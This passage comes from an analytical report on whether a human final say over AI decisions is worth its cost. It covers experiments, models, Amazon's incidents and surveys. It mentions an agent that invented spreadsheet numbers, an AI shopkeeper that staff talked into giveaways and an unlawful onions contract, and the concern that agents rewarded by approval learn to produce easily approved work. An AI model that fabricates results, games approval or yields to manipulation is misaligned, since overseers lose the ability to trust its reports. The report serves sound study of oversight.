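Hidden errors also change the cost comparison. Two of the agent set-ups cost $0.94 and $2.39 per task, compared with $24.79 for a person. If a company tries the $2.39 agent first and pays a person only when it fails, and it fails half the time, the average cost is about $14.80 per task, plus the cost of checking. That is still a good saving, but only if somebody notices every failure. The agents in this study date from 2025, so failure rates should be lower now.

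### Shops run by AI

Running a shop is a harder test than a single project because small mistakes in pricing and ordering add up. In spring 2025, in a trial called Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The AI chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work.

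The shop lost money, and its value fell from $1,000 to less than $800. The AI sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, gave discounts to customers who argued for them, and didn't take up an offer of $100 for soft drinks it could have bought for $15. Anthropic said it wouldn't hire the AI to run such a business.

In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase with newer models and better tools for tracking costs and customers. Weeks with losses became much rarer. Making the AI check prices and delivery times before answering customers helped a good deal. Anthropic also added an AI "chief executive" to supervise the shopkeeper, but this helped much less because the supervisor was also too generous to customers.

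Staff could still talk the system into bad ideas, including a contract to buy onions in the future at a fixed price, which US law forbids. When The Wall Street Journal tried a version in its newsroom, journalists persuaded the AI to give products away.

Neither phase included a similar shop with a human manager or a human approving each price, so Project Vend can't show how much either would have added. Its customers were also unusually keen to trick the shopkeeper. The second phase suggests that fixed rules can do some of a supervisor's job. A program that blocks any sale below cost would have prevented the losses on the metal cubes without a person watching.

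## Does a human final say keep its value as AI improves?

A human final say usually becomes less valuable as AI improves, because the reviewer has fewer errors to fix but just as many cases to read. If the shoe shop's AI improved from 900 correct decisions in 1,000 to 990, even a perfect reviewer could fix only 10 errors. At 4 euros a review, each fix would have to be worth more than 400 euros to cover the cost. But fixing the remaining errors may be worth that much, especially if the company trusts a better AI with bigger decisions.

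Some researchers also worry that people review less well when the AI is better. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment with recruiters, but the results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. Most of the other work is mathematical modeling, which shows how the problem could arise but not how often it does.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether recruiters make less effort when they have better AI. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, considering only the applicants' ability at maths. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

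The experiment randomly gave recruiters either no AI or one of three AIs, and those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was. The results cover the last 32 applications, which followed a practice round with feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI that recruiters had | Accuracy of the AI alone | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
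|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker | 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| Better | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each application with the weaker AI than with the better one, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. They were also one point more accurate with the weaker AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The weaker AI's advantage was clearer on a 10-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, though its statistical significance was still borderline.

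Recruiters using the better AI were right only 74% of the time because they overrode about a quarter of its recommendations. They would have been right 85% of the time if they had approved them all without looking, so the title is misleading in suggesting that they trusted the AI too much. The published averages imply that, per 1,000 applications, recruiters fixed about 78 of the AI's 150 errors and spoiled about 184 of its correct decisions. These counts are rough, and the same calculation for the weaker AI implies that recruiters fixed nearly all its errors, which is hard to believe.

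Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters without AI. This suggests that the weaker AI made recruiters look harder, rather than that the better AI made them less attentive than usual. The weaker AI had this effect mainly on experienced recruiters, who also gained less than others from the perfect AI because they were less willing to follow it.

Dell'Acqua concludes that a company may get better results by giving its staff a less accurate AI. That could make sense where full automation is impossible. Otherwise, the company would do better to let the 85%-accurate AI decide alone, because it beat recruiters who used either imperfect AI by about 10 points.

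The recruiter experiment dates from around 2021, judging by the paper's references, before ChatGPT. Later evidence is mostly indirect, since the pooled laboratory experiments compared different tasks, not better and worse AI on the same task. Repeating the recruiter experiment with a current language model would be useful, since the model's written reasons might make recruiters more or less careful.

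### When checking stops being worth the effort

Dell'Acqua explains the danger with a simple model in which a reviewer can accept the AI's recommendation or make the effort to check it. Checking always reveals the right answer. The reviewer checks only if the chance that the AI is wrong, multiplied by what a right decision is worth to them, outweighs the effort of checking.

Suppose a reviewer checks the AI's recommendation only when it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the AI is 88% likely to be right, the reviewer checks and always decides correctly. If a better AI is 92% likely to be right, the reviewer accepts its recommendation and is wrong 8% of the time, so the better AI makes the final decisions worse. As the AI improves further, accuracy rises again and approaches 100% without any checking.

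The reviewer is sensible to accept the recommendation without checking it, since accepting is worth 92% of a right decision's full value on average, while checking is worth 90% after subtracting the effort. This is a problem for the company only if it loses more from an error than the reviewer does. That is common, since a recruiter who picks the wrong person may lose a small bonus while the employer pays a bad hire's salary for a year. But the 90% figure assumes that checking always leads to the right decision, which is generous, as the recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time.

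Paying reviewers for accuracy gets more expensive as the AI improves. Suppose a company pays a bonus for each correct final decision, and careful review catches half of the AI's errors. Careful review raises the chance of a bonus by five percentage points if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but by only half a point if it is wrong 1% of the time. The bonus needed to make up for one euro's worth of effort therefore rises from 20 euros to 200. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining any human effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. A company might sensibly decide long before that point that the review isn't worth paying for.

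### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a careful reviewer can go wrong by misjudging how much of the AI's advice is new. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, study *correlation neglect*, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. Suppose a shop manager expects high demand because of a local festival, and the AI's forecast is also high. If the AI has already allowed for the festival, a manager who treats its forecast as independent confirmation will give the festival too much weight and order too much stock.

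In their model, the person and the AI each know a number of equally useful facts and base a forecast on them. When the person treats the two forecasts as independent, the average squared error is

error = 1/T + 2λa/T²

Here, a is the precision of the AI's forecast, meaning 1 divided by its variance, and λ is the share of the AI's facts that the person already knows. T is the total precision of the AI's forecast, the person's forecast and whatever both knew beforehand. The second term is the penalty for overlap, which is zero if the AI and the person share no facts.

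The table applies the model to a manager who knows 10 facts, including half of those the AI uses. Errors are scaled so that a forecast made without any of the facts has an error of 1. The manager's own forecast always has an error of 0.50.

| Facts the AI uses | AI alone | Manager who counts shared facts twice | Manager who combines the forecasts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
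| 10 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 14 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 18 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Once the AI has more than about 14 facts, full automation does better than the manager who counts shared facts twice. A manager who combined the forecasts correctly would still beat the AI as long as they had a fact it lacked. But an AI with 18 facts already has nine of the manager's ten, so this advantage is tiny, and the cost of the manager's time could easily outweigh it.

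A human final say is less useful when the manager knows more of the AI's facts. If the manager knows more than half of them, a weak AI makes the manager's forecasts worse. In this example, if the manager knows more than 75% of them, a manager with AI never does better than both the manager alone and the AI alone. The company should then let the manager forecast alone until the AI is better, and let the AI forecast alone after that.

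Amin and colleagues conclude from a model that automation eventually outperforms people using AI if the AI keeps improving and people's use of it doesn't. They did not observe this in companies, though they cite experiments in which people, including radiologists, overlooked how much the AI's information overlapped with their own. They suggest training AI to predict what people miss, which is how the complementary algorithm in the online hiring experiment improved decisions. Another option is to show reviewers which parts of the AI's evidence are new to them.

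### More work and less time to review it

AI also lets people start more work, which can leave less time to review each piece. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who sets up a project, lets the AI attempt it and then reviews the result. With limited hours, the worker has to choose between reviewing each project more thoroughly and completing more projects:

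successful projects = hours / (setup time + review time) × (1 − share the AI gets wrong × share of those errors that review misses)

The worker chooses the review time that seems best, given what they believe about the AI. The table applies the model to an invented case in which the worker has 100 hours, each project takes an hour to set up, and an hour of review catches 63% of errors.

| AI's real success rate | Rate the worker believes | Review per project | Projects | Successful projects |
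|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 69 minutes of the worker's own work | 47 | 32 |
| 10% | 19% | 50 minutes | 54 | 33 |
| 30% | 50% | None | 100 | 30 |
| 30% | 30% | 36 minutes | 63 | 38 |
| 50% | 74% | None | 100 | 50 |

When the AI's success rate rises from 10% to 30%, a worker who overrates it stops reviewing its work and completes 30 projects successfully instead of 33, which is worse than working without AI. A worker who knew its real success rate would complete 38. Once the AI succeeds half the time, skipping the review is the right choice in this example, so overrating the AI no longer does harm.

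Qi and Wang prove that such a dip occurs whenever workers overrate the AI by enough. If workers underrate it, output still grows as the AI improves, but more slowly. During the dip, profit falls faster than output because the company also pays for the AI on every extra project. Qi and Wang probably understate the danger because they treat a failed project as worth nothing, while a faulty contract or software update can cost far more than the time spent on it.

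The paper has no new data. It cites a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR, in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster but took 19% longer with them. Afterwards they still believed the tools had saved time. This is evidence that people can badly overrate AI's benefits, but it doesn't show that better AI reduces output. The tools have also improved a great deal since then.

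Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that AI agents produce plans, actions and reports faster than anyone can read them. Agents also ask for permission so often that people may stop paying attention to what they approve, known as approval fatigue. Suppose an engineer has four hours a day to review 20 software changes, or 12 minutes for each. If agents raise the number to 60, each change gets four minutes. Even if the share of faulty changes falls from 10% to 5%, the number of faulty changes rises from two a day to three.

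Their position paper relies on other people's research and includes no new experiment. In some of that research, experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an eight-month study at an American technology company, where higher productivity came with mental fatigue and weaker decisions. These observations make the concern plausible, but they don't show how many errors reviewers missed or whether the AI would have done better alone.

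Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that poor review could make future agents worse. If developers count users' approval as success when training an agent, tired users may reward work that is easy to approve instead of work that is correct. The paper doesn't test this hypothesis.

Too little time for review also weakens the argument that a human final say makes someone accountable. The Straits Times mentions researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. A reviewer with four minutes per change can sign every approval without having a real chance to prevent errors.

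### Losing the skill to take over

Reviewers may also lose the knowledge they need to spot an error. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because operators get less practice as machines improve but still have to handle the cases in which the machines fail. *The Institutional Window* (2026) includes a formula for how much work people would have to keep doing to maintain their skill:

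minimum share of cases people must work on = γ / (φπ + γ)

The AI's failure rate is π, people learn from working on its failures at rate φ, and their skill fades at rate γ when they leave cases to it.

Suppose φ is ten times γ. If the AI fails in 10% of cases, people have to work on half of all cases to keep their skill. If it fails in 1%, they have to work on 91%, because they see so few failures to learn from. Doing that much work by hand would use up most of the time the AI saves.

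The result depends on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. If they also learn from checking its correct answers, they need less practice. The required share still rises as the AI improves, unless correct answers teach them as much as failures do. A company could also ask whether every reviewer needs the skill or a few specialists could keep it.

### Did Amazon make senior engineers approve AI-assisted code?

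Amazon became a popular example of a company adding human review because of AI, but it denies introducing the best-known rule, that junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes. In March 2026, its shopping site had four severe incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The Financial Times reported that Amazon would introduce the approval rule, and outlets such as The Decoder repeated this in *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

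Amazon said it was false that engineers working with AI tools faced new approval requirements. It also said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives both accounts. Roytburg adds that an internal document originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before staff met to discuss the incidents.

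Amazon seems to have tightened its checks more generally. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems*, which relies on a Business Insider report, describes a temporary rule requiring two people to review each change to about 335 important systems. The rule could be consistent with Amazon's denial if it covered all changes, whether or not AI had helped write them.

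In the one incident that Amazon linked to AI, an engineer followed wrong advice that a tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, so a person had the final say and still made the mistake. Amazon also blamed its own systems for letting the error spread further than it should have. Limiting the damage any single change can do might have helped more than requiring another person's approval.

Amazon's statement and these reports don't cover whether the extra review reduced failures or how much of engineers' time it took. If outages later fell, the extra review might not be the cause, because Amazon also planned automated safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages*. Amazon could test the effect of extra review by randomly assigning some lower-risk changes to either one reviewer or two, then comparing the failures and delays.

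Amazon has since changed its guidelines for engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI engineers use, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*. This might help with review, because Qi and Wang warn that companies that reward the use of AI encourage employees to overrate it.

### What might keep reviewers useful

The best-supported remedy is to have people review only the cases where they are likely to help, as the results at Zalando and the car-parts chain suggest. As the AI improves, the company can send people a smaller share of cases. It should still have someone check a random sample of the rest, because an AI can give a wrong answer a high confidence score.

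In Lu's lending experiment at a real company, showing reviewers the AI's reasons made their overrides more accurate. But seeing those reasons can lead people to neglect their own knowledge.

Companies could also ask reviewers to record their own decision before they see the AI's, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. The metals retailer's salespeople all did this, so that experiment can't show whether the order mattered. The method takes as much time per case as working without AI, so it is hard to justify for routine decisions.

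Rewarding people for finding errors is less well tested. The closest company example is the Chinese lender, which counted defaults in its officers' evaluations and got mixed results. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had a bonus for accuracy and still changed many of the better AI's correct decisions to wrong ones. Rewarding every override would make that worse, so a company would have to reward only the overrides that turn out to be right.

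Planted errors could make such a reward affordable. If a company secretly adds five known errors to every 100 cases, reviewers have something to find even when the AI almost never fails, and the company learns how many errors they miss. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors as a test of attention and suggest that reviewers who miss them could be given a break or retraining. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of surveillance, and that a measure can stop being useful once people aim for it. Reviewers might learn to recognise the planted errors and miss the real ones. The paper reports no trial of the idea in a company.

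Airlines have long encouraged pilots to practice flying by hand. Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar practice without AI for people who oversee AI agents, along with breaks and rotation between tasks. None of the field experiments in pricing, lending or hiring tested these measures. A company could test regular practice by having a random half of its reviewers work without AI one day a week, then comparing how many of the AI's errors each group catches on the other days.

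## What do business surveys and company claims about the co-pilot model prove?

Business surveys show that the co-pilot model is popular and that few executives trust AI to run important work alone. They don't show which arrangement gives better results, because they recorded executives' choices and opinions without comparing the decisions made under each one. Most claims for full automation have the same weakness.

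Three surveys are especially prominent. TELUS Digital's *Deployed but Not Optimized* (2026) reports a survey of customer-service executives. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed business leaders and found that only 6% of companies fully trusted AI agents with core work, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Fortune*. The third is KPMG's quarterly series, which includes the *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026).

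| Survey | Who answered | Subject | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TELUS Digital | 815 executives with authority over contact centres in 12 countries, early 2026 | How their companies handle customer service | TELUS Digital, which sells customer-service technology and advice |
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, in Lichtenberg | 603 business and technology leaders worldwide, July 2025 | How far they trust AI agents | Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services |
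| KPMG, second quarter of 2026 | 204 leaders of US organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, April and May 2026 | How they manage AI agents and who is accountable | KPMG's own survey; the firm sells advice on AI |

All four companies that paid for these surveys have something to sell to the executives who read the results. For example, the TELUS survey found that most companies lack AI tools for checking the quality of their service, and TELUS Digital's *Enterprise CX AI* (2026) introduces the company's own assessment service. Having something to sell may influence which questions a sponsor asks and which answers it publicises, but it doesn't make the answers false.

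### What the customer-service survey counted

Ryan Strategic Advisory, a consultancy, carried out the TELUS survey by telephone and asked executives, "Which best describes your organization's approach to CX [customer experience]?" For each kind of customer service, they could choose human agents without AI, basic automation, human agents assisted by AI, or fully autonomous AI. Human agents assisted by AI were the most common choice for technical support (61%), customer retention (61%), onboarding new customers (60%), sales growth (58%), complaints (54%) and billing (51%).

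Executives could choose every answer that applied, so these percentages show the share of companies using each approach, not the share of customers it serves. Suppose a phone company lets AI settle 90% of billing questions alone and gives AI assistance to the staff who handle the rest. It would choose both answers, and they would count equally. The press release also omits the percentages for the other three approaches, so readers can't tell how much less common full automation was.

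The top answer, "human agents assisted by AI", also covers more than humans making the final decisions. A company could reasonably choose it if its software only finds the right manual page while the employee talks to the customer.

TELUS Digital's *You deployed AI in your contact center. Now what?*, which introduces a podcast episode about the survey, says that human agents with AI led in six of the seven functions measured. The press release lists only six functions and says this approach led in all of them, so it seems to omit the one where another approach came first.

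The claim became stronger as it was repeated. The press release said that human agents with AI "outpaced" the other approaches, meaning that more executives chose them. CXM's *Autonomous AI Lost the Contact Centre to Humans and AI, Study Reveals* said "outperformed" instead, though the survey had not measured performance. The article does warn that most companies have no automated way to tell whether their combination of people and AI works.

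Only 32% of the companies used AI to check service quality and coach staff. The others may still track their results by listening to calls or reading customer ratings. But an executive's account of an arrangement they chose is a poor substitute for a comparison with a control group. The survey is good evidence that many companies still want people in customer service, but it gives no reason to think those people should approve what the AI writes.

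### Trust in agents and bans on autonomous decisions

In a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey, 6% of leaders fully trusted AI agents to run core business processes autonomously. But 43% trusted agents with limited or routine tasks only, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or less important processes. The 6% figure alone therefore makes leaders sound more hostile to automation than they were. A leader whose company lets AI handle routine refunds on its own, but not the company's accounts, could easily be among the 43%.

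Few of these leaders had much experience with AI agents. Only 9% said their organisation had fully deployed them, and 12% thought they had adequate controls for risk and governance. Some may have distrusted their own systems and data as much as they distrusted the AI. Still, 72% said the benefits of agents outweighed the risks.

The answers also date from July 2025, and agents have since become far better at freelance projects such as those in the Remote Labor Index. Executives may have been right to distrust agents then, but their answers don't show whether they should distrust agents today.

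In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026), 43% of leaders had identified high-risk uses in which AI agents may not make decisions autonomously. KPMG reported 49% for the third quarter. If both surveys had about 200 respondents, as the second-quarter survey did, each percentage has a margin of error of about seven points, so chance could easily explain the rise.

A company can also ban some autonomous decisions and still automate many others. One that forbids AI to dismiss employees would count among the 49% even if AI set all its prices. In the same quarter, the share of organisations building, testing or deploying agents rose from 53% to 62%, so companies were adopting agents while setting limits on them.

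Blake (2026), in *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice*, reports a much larger change among technology companies, where the share with such bans rose from 22% to 67% in a single quarter. KPMG's *Q2 2026 AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology* (2026) covered 100 leaders in that industry. A 45-point jump in a sample of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is also hard to believe that nearly half the industry introduced such bans in three months. Different companies may have answered, or the wording of the question may have changed.

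Other survey answers have changed almost as suddenly. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q3 2025* (2025) found that the share of leaders who would require human oversight of agents rose from 45% to 61% in one quarter. Such swings are a reason not to treat one quarter's figure as leaders' settled judgement about what works.

KPMG's term "human-in-the-loop" can also mislead. In the second quarter of 2026, 52% of leaders planned to have a person validate agents' outputs without overseeing each action or decision. A person who checks only the finished spreadsheet might not notice that an agent invented the numbers, as one agent did in the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study.

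### Do better-controlled companies earn more from AI?

KPMG's global survey for the third quarter of 2026 seems to come closer to measuring results. It covered 2,131 executives in 20 countries, according to newmoney's *KPMG*. Among organisations that reported established returns from AI, 86% had a formal system for managing and controlling it, compared with 31% of those still experimenting.

In ITPro's *UK firms sharpen AI governance focus*, KPMG's Paul Henninger argues that companies with strong leadership and oversight will be best placed to turn investment into performance. He may be right, but the survey can't show it, because companies that have used AI for longer have had more time both to earn returns and to set up controls. Earnings from AI could also fund the controls. A retailer that earns millions from an AI pricing system can afford a compliance team and has more to lose if the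 system fails.

The controls in this survey also aren't the same as giving humans the final say. They include software that limits what a model can do, which companies can use with full automation too. The survey also relies on executives' own reports of returns. Only 12% of organisations consistently assessed AI's value against its cost, and even among those that reported returns, 48% did.

A company could get a clearer answer by introducing review in randomly chosen branches first.

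### The claim that human review cuts errors from 40% to 8%

One claim in favour of human review looks much more like the missing comparison. Blockchain.News' *AI ROI Comparison* (2026) reports that agents using the same AI model on the same complex tasks made errors on 40% of them when working autonomously and 8% with human review. If these figures came from a real experiment, they would be among the strongest evidence for human review.

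The article's source is a social-media post from 7 January 2026 by @godofprompt, an account that shares advice on writing instructions for AI. The article mentions "a recent analysis" but doesn't specify who did it, which company it covered, what the tasks were, how many there were or what counted as an error. Nobody can check the result without these details.

Even if the figures are right, the cost comparison doesn't make sense, because it compares the waste from one system with the total cost of the other. The autonomous agents supposedly wasted $50,000 a month on calls to the AI model, while the reviewed agents cost $12,000 a month in total, including the people. Blockchain.News subtracts one from the other and multiplies the difference by 12 to claim savings of more than $450,000 a year. It later attributes savings of this size to "verified case studies from 2024", without naming any.

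To cut the error rate from 40% to 8%, a reviewer would have to fix at least 320 of the AI's 400 errors in every 1,000 tasks, and more if they also spoiled some correct work. A programmer who can test each piece of code might manage that. But the online raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions corrected only about a fifth of its errors, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters fixed about half of those made by the better AI. Such a large reduction would be remarkable and needs better evidence than usual, but this claim has almost none.

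### Claims for full automation

Claims that AI can do without people deserve the same scrutiny. Blake writes that fully autonomous systems complete transactions "substantially faster" than supervised ones, but gives no measurement or source. Removing a person very likely saves time, but the faster decisions may be worse, and somebody may have to correct them later.

Forecasts are no better as evidence. CXM cites predictions by the research firm Gartner that AI agents will resolve 80% of routine customer-service problems without human help by 2029, and that companies will cancel more than 40% of AI agent projects by the end of 2027. Neither prediction measures what an agent achieved, though people quote the first to promote automation and the second to oppose it. A company might also cancel a project because it cost too much, even if the agent made good decisions.

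CXM reports that AI agents succeed at roughly 30% of multi-step tasks, citing researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Salesforce. The article doesn't identify the agents or give a test date, and agents have improved so fast that an undated success rate is of little use. A low success rate for AI alone also doesn't show that people reviewing its work would do better than people doing the work themselves.

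A vendor's automation rate can be accurate but much higher than the share of working time saved. Suppose a company gets 1,000 requests, of which 800 are easy and take an employee two minutes each, while 200 are hard and take 20 minutes each, for a total of 5,600 minutes. An agent that handles all the easy requests automates 80% of the cases but saves only 1,600 minutes, or 29% of the time. If an employee spends a minute checking each of its answers, the saving falls to 14%.

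Gartner's *Ditch the Full Autonomy Fantasy Before It Kills Your AI Agent Renewals* (2026) warns technology companies that they may lose clients if they promised full autonomy, because buyers are comparing the human oversight they still need with the job cuts they expected. Gartner's proposed solution includes measures that "redefine ROI [return on investment] in your favor". A buyer would do better to choose the measures before signing the contract. Companies reporting on their own use of AI can also lack a control group, as Klarna did when it estimated how many employees its assistant had replaced.

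Executives who defend human control also make claims they can't support. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Mike Kazmier of the holding company Banyan Software says there is no chance that businesses will let AI run fully autonomously, and compares agents to brilliant five-year-olds who may run in front of a car. Yet Zalando's algorithm already sets most prices without anyone approving them. Cognizant, a technology services company, says in the same article that its staff must approve certain transactions, such as those that need legal review, and that it gives agents more freedom as it comes to trust them. This gradual approach is sensible, but the company gives no results.

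### Is a human final say worth keeping so that someone can answer for the decision?

A company may want a human reviewer for its decisions even if the reviewer makes them no more accurate or popular, because somebody can then answer for each decision. Suppose two lenders wrongly refuse the same share of applicants. The first treats its applicants better because a rejected applicant can find out who made the decision, ask for the reasons and argue with that person. At the second, a model refuses the loan and nobody can explain why.

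A named decision-maker may also have more reason to take care, because an employee, unlike an AI, can lose their job or reputation. If whoever makes a decision has to face its consequences, a person seems necessary.

The best-known objection is Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a person working with an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, protecting the system and the organisation behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened. The shoe shop's employee who must clear 400 refunds an hour is in this position. The employee's name is on every wrong refusal, but the manager caused many of them by allowing nine seconds per request.

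If everyone blames the human reviewer, nobody may fix the model or the workload, and the company can end up less answerable than it would be without a reviewer. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares vague claims about a human in the loop to greenwashing, in which a company makes itself look better for the environment than it is. The paper cites Ben Green's argument that rules requiring human oversight let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. Green was writing about governments, but companies have the same temptation. They may also have a legal incentive, since some protections in EU law apply only to decisions made without human involvement.

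### Authority, time and records

Those who want humans to make the final decisions can reply that Elish's objection applies to badly designed jobs. Dan Leiva, who runs an advisory firm, tells TechTarget that companies must name the person responsible and let that person stop a decision without being punished for it. Otherwise, he says, nobody will stop one.

A reviewer's authority is useless without enough time to look at the case. Reviewers also need records of what the AI recommended, what was on the screen, how long the review took and why they agreed or disagreed. If a customer later complains, these records can show whether the reviewer was careless or had no real chance to catch the error, which protects both the employee and the customer.

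Many companies aren't ready to oversee AI agents. In KPMG's second-quarter survey, 43% of leaders said human oversight skills were among the biggest challenges in deploying agents, and 33% said overrides happened case by case, without formal criteria. Without criteria, companies will find it hard to judge afterwards whether an override was reasonable.

The reply to Elish is convincing, but it makes keeping a person answerable expensive. The shoe shop's ten-minute reviews cost 4,000 euros per 1,000 requests, while nine-second reviews would cost 60 euros. A company that wants to be able to say a person decided has a strong reason to choose the nine-second reviews, which are the kind Elish warns about.

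Accountability also doesn't always require a person to approve every case. When KPMG asked who was accountable for decisions that AI informed or carried out, 32% of leaders named the chief executive or executive committee, and 34% named another top executive. These executives don't review individual refunds, but they can still answer for the choice of model, the number of staff and the errors the company tolerates. They also have more control over these things than a reviewer does.

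Unlike an executive, an appeals desk can explain why one customer's refund was refused. If 50 of the shop's 1,000 customers appeal and each case takes ten minutes, the reviews cost 200 euros, compared with 4,000 for reviewing every case. The shop could automate the first decision, give the appeals staff authority to reverse it, and make a named executive responsible for the whole system.

This works less well when people don't know something went wrong or when it is too late to fix it. A job applicant may never learn why an employer rejected them, and the job may be gone by the time they appeal. The case for giving a human the final say is therefore stronger in hiring than in refunds, provided the reviewer has enough time to use that authority.

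### Has anyone measured the benefit?

The company experiments in pricing, lending, hiring and customer service measured outcomes such as profits, job offers and customer ratings. None measured answerability, that is, whether people harmed by a decision could get a true explanation, or whether having a person with the final say made mistakes easier to correct.

The Chinese lender came closest when it began to judge loan officers partly by their default rates. Chen and colleagues found mixed results for the profitability of the officers' decisions, but they did not measure whether borrowers could hold anyone to account. The American survey of job seekers measured how much people wanted a human to decide, and they could want that even if the human had no real control.

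Wilson and colleagues plan to study how often people who work with AI override it and how they divide responsibility in practice. That research would help show how many reviewers have real influence over decisions. To measure what human final decisions add to answerability, a company could randomly assign refund requests either to a person who makes the final decision or to full automation with an appeals desk. An outside auditor could then check a sample of refusals from each group, including those nobody complained about. The auditor could compare how many wrong refusals the company had corrected within a month, whether the explanations were true, and what each arrangement cost.
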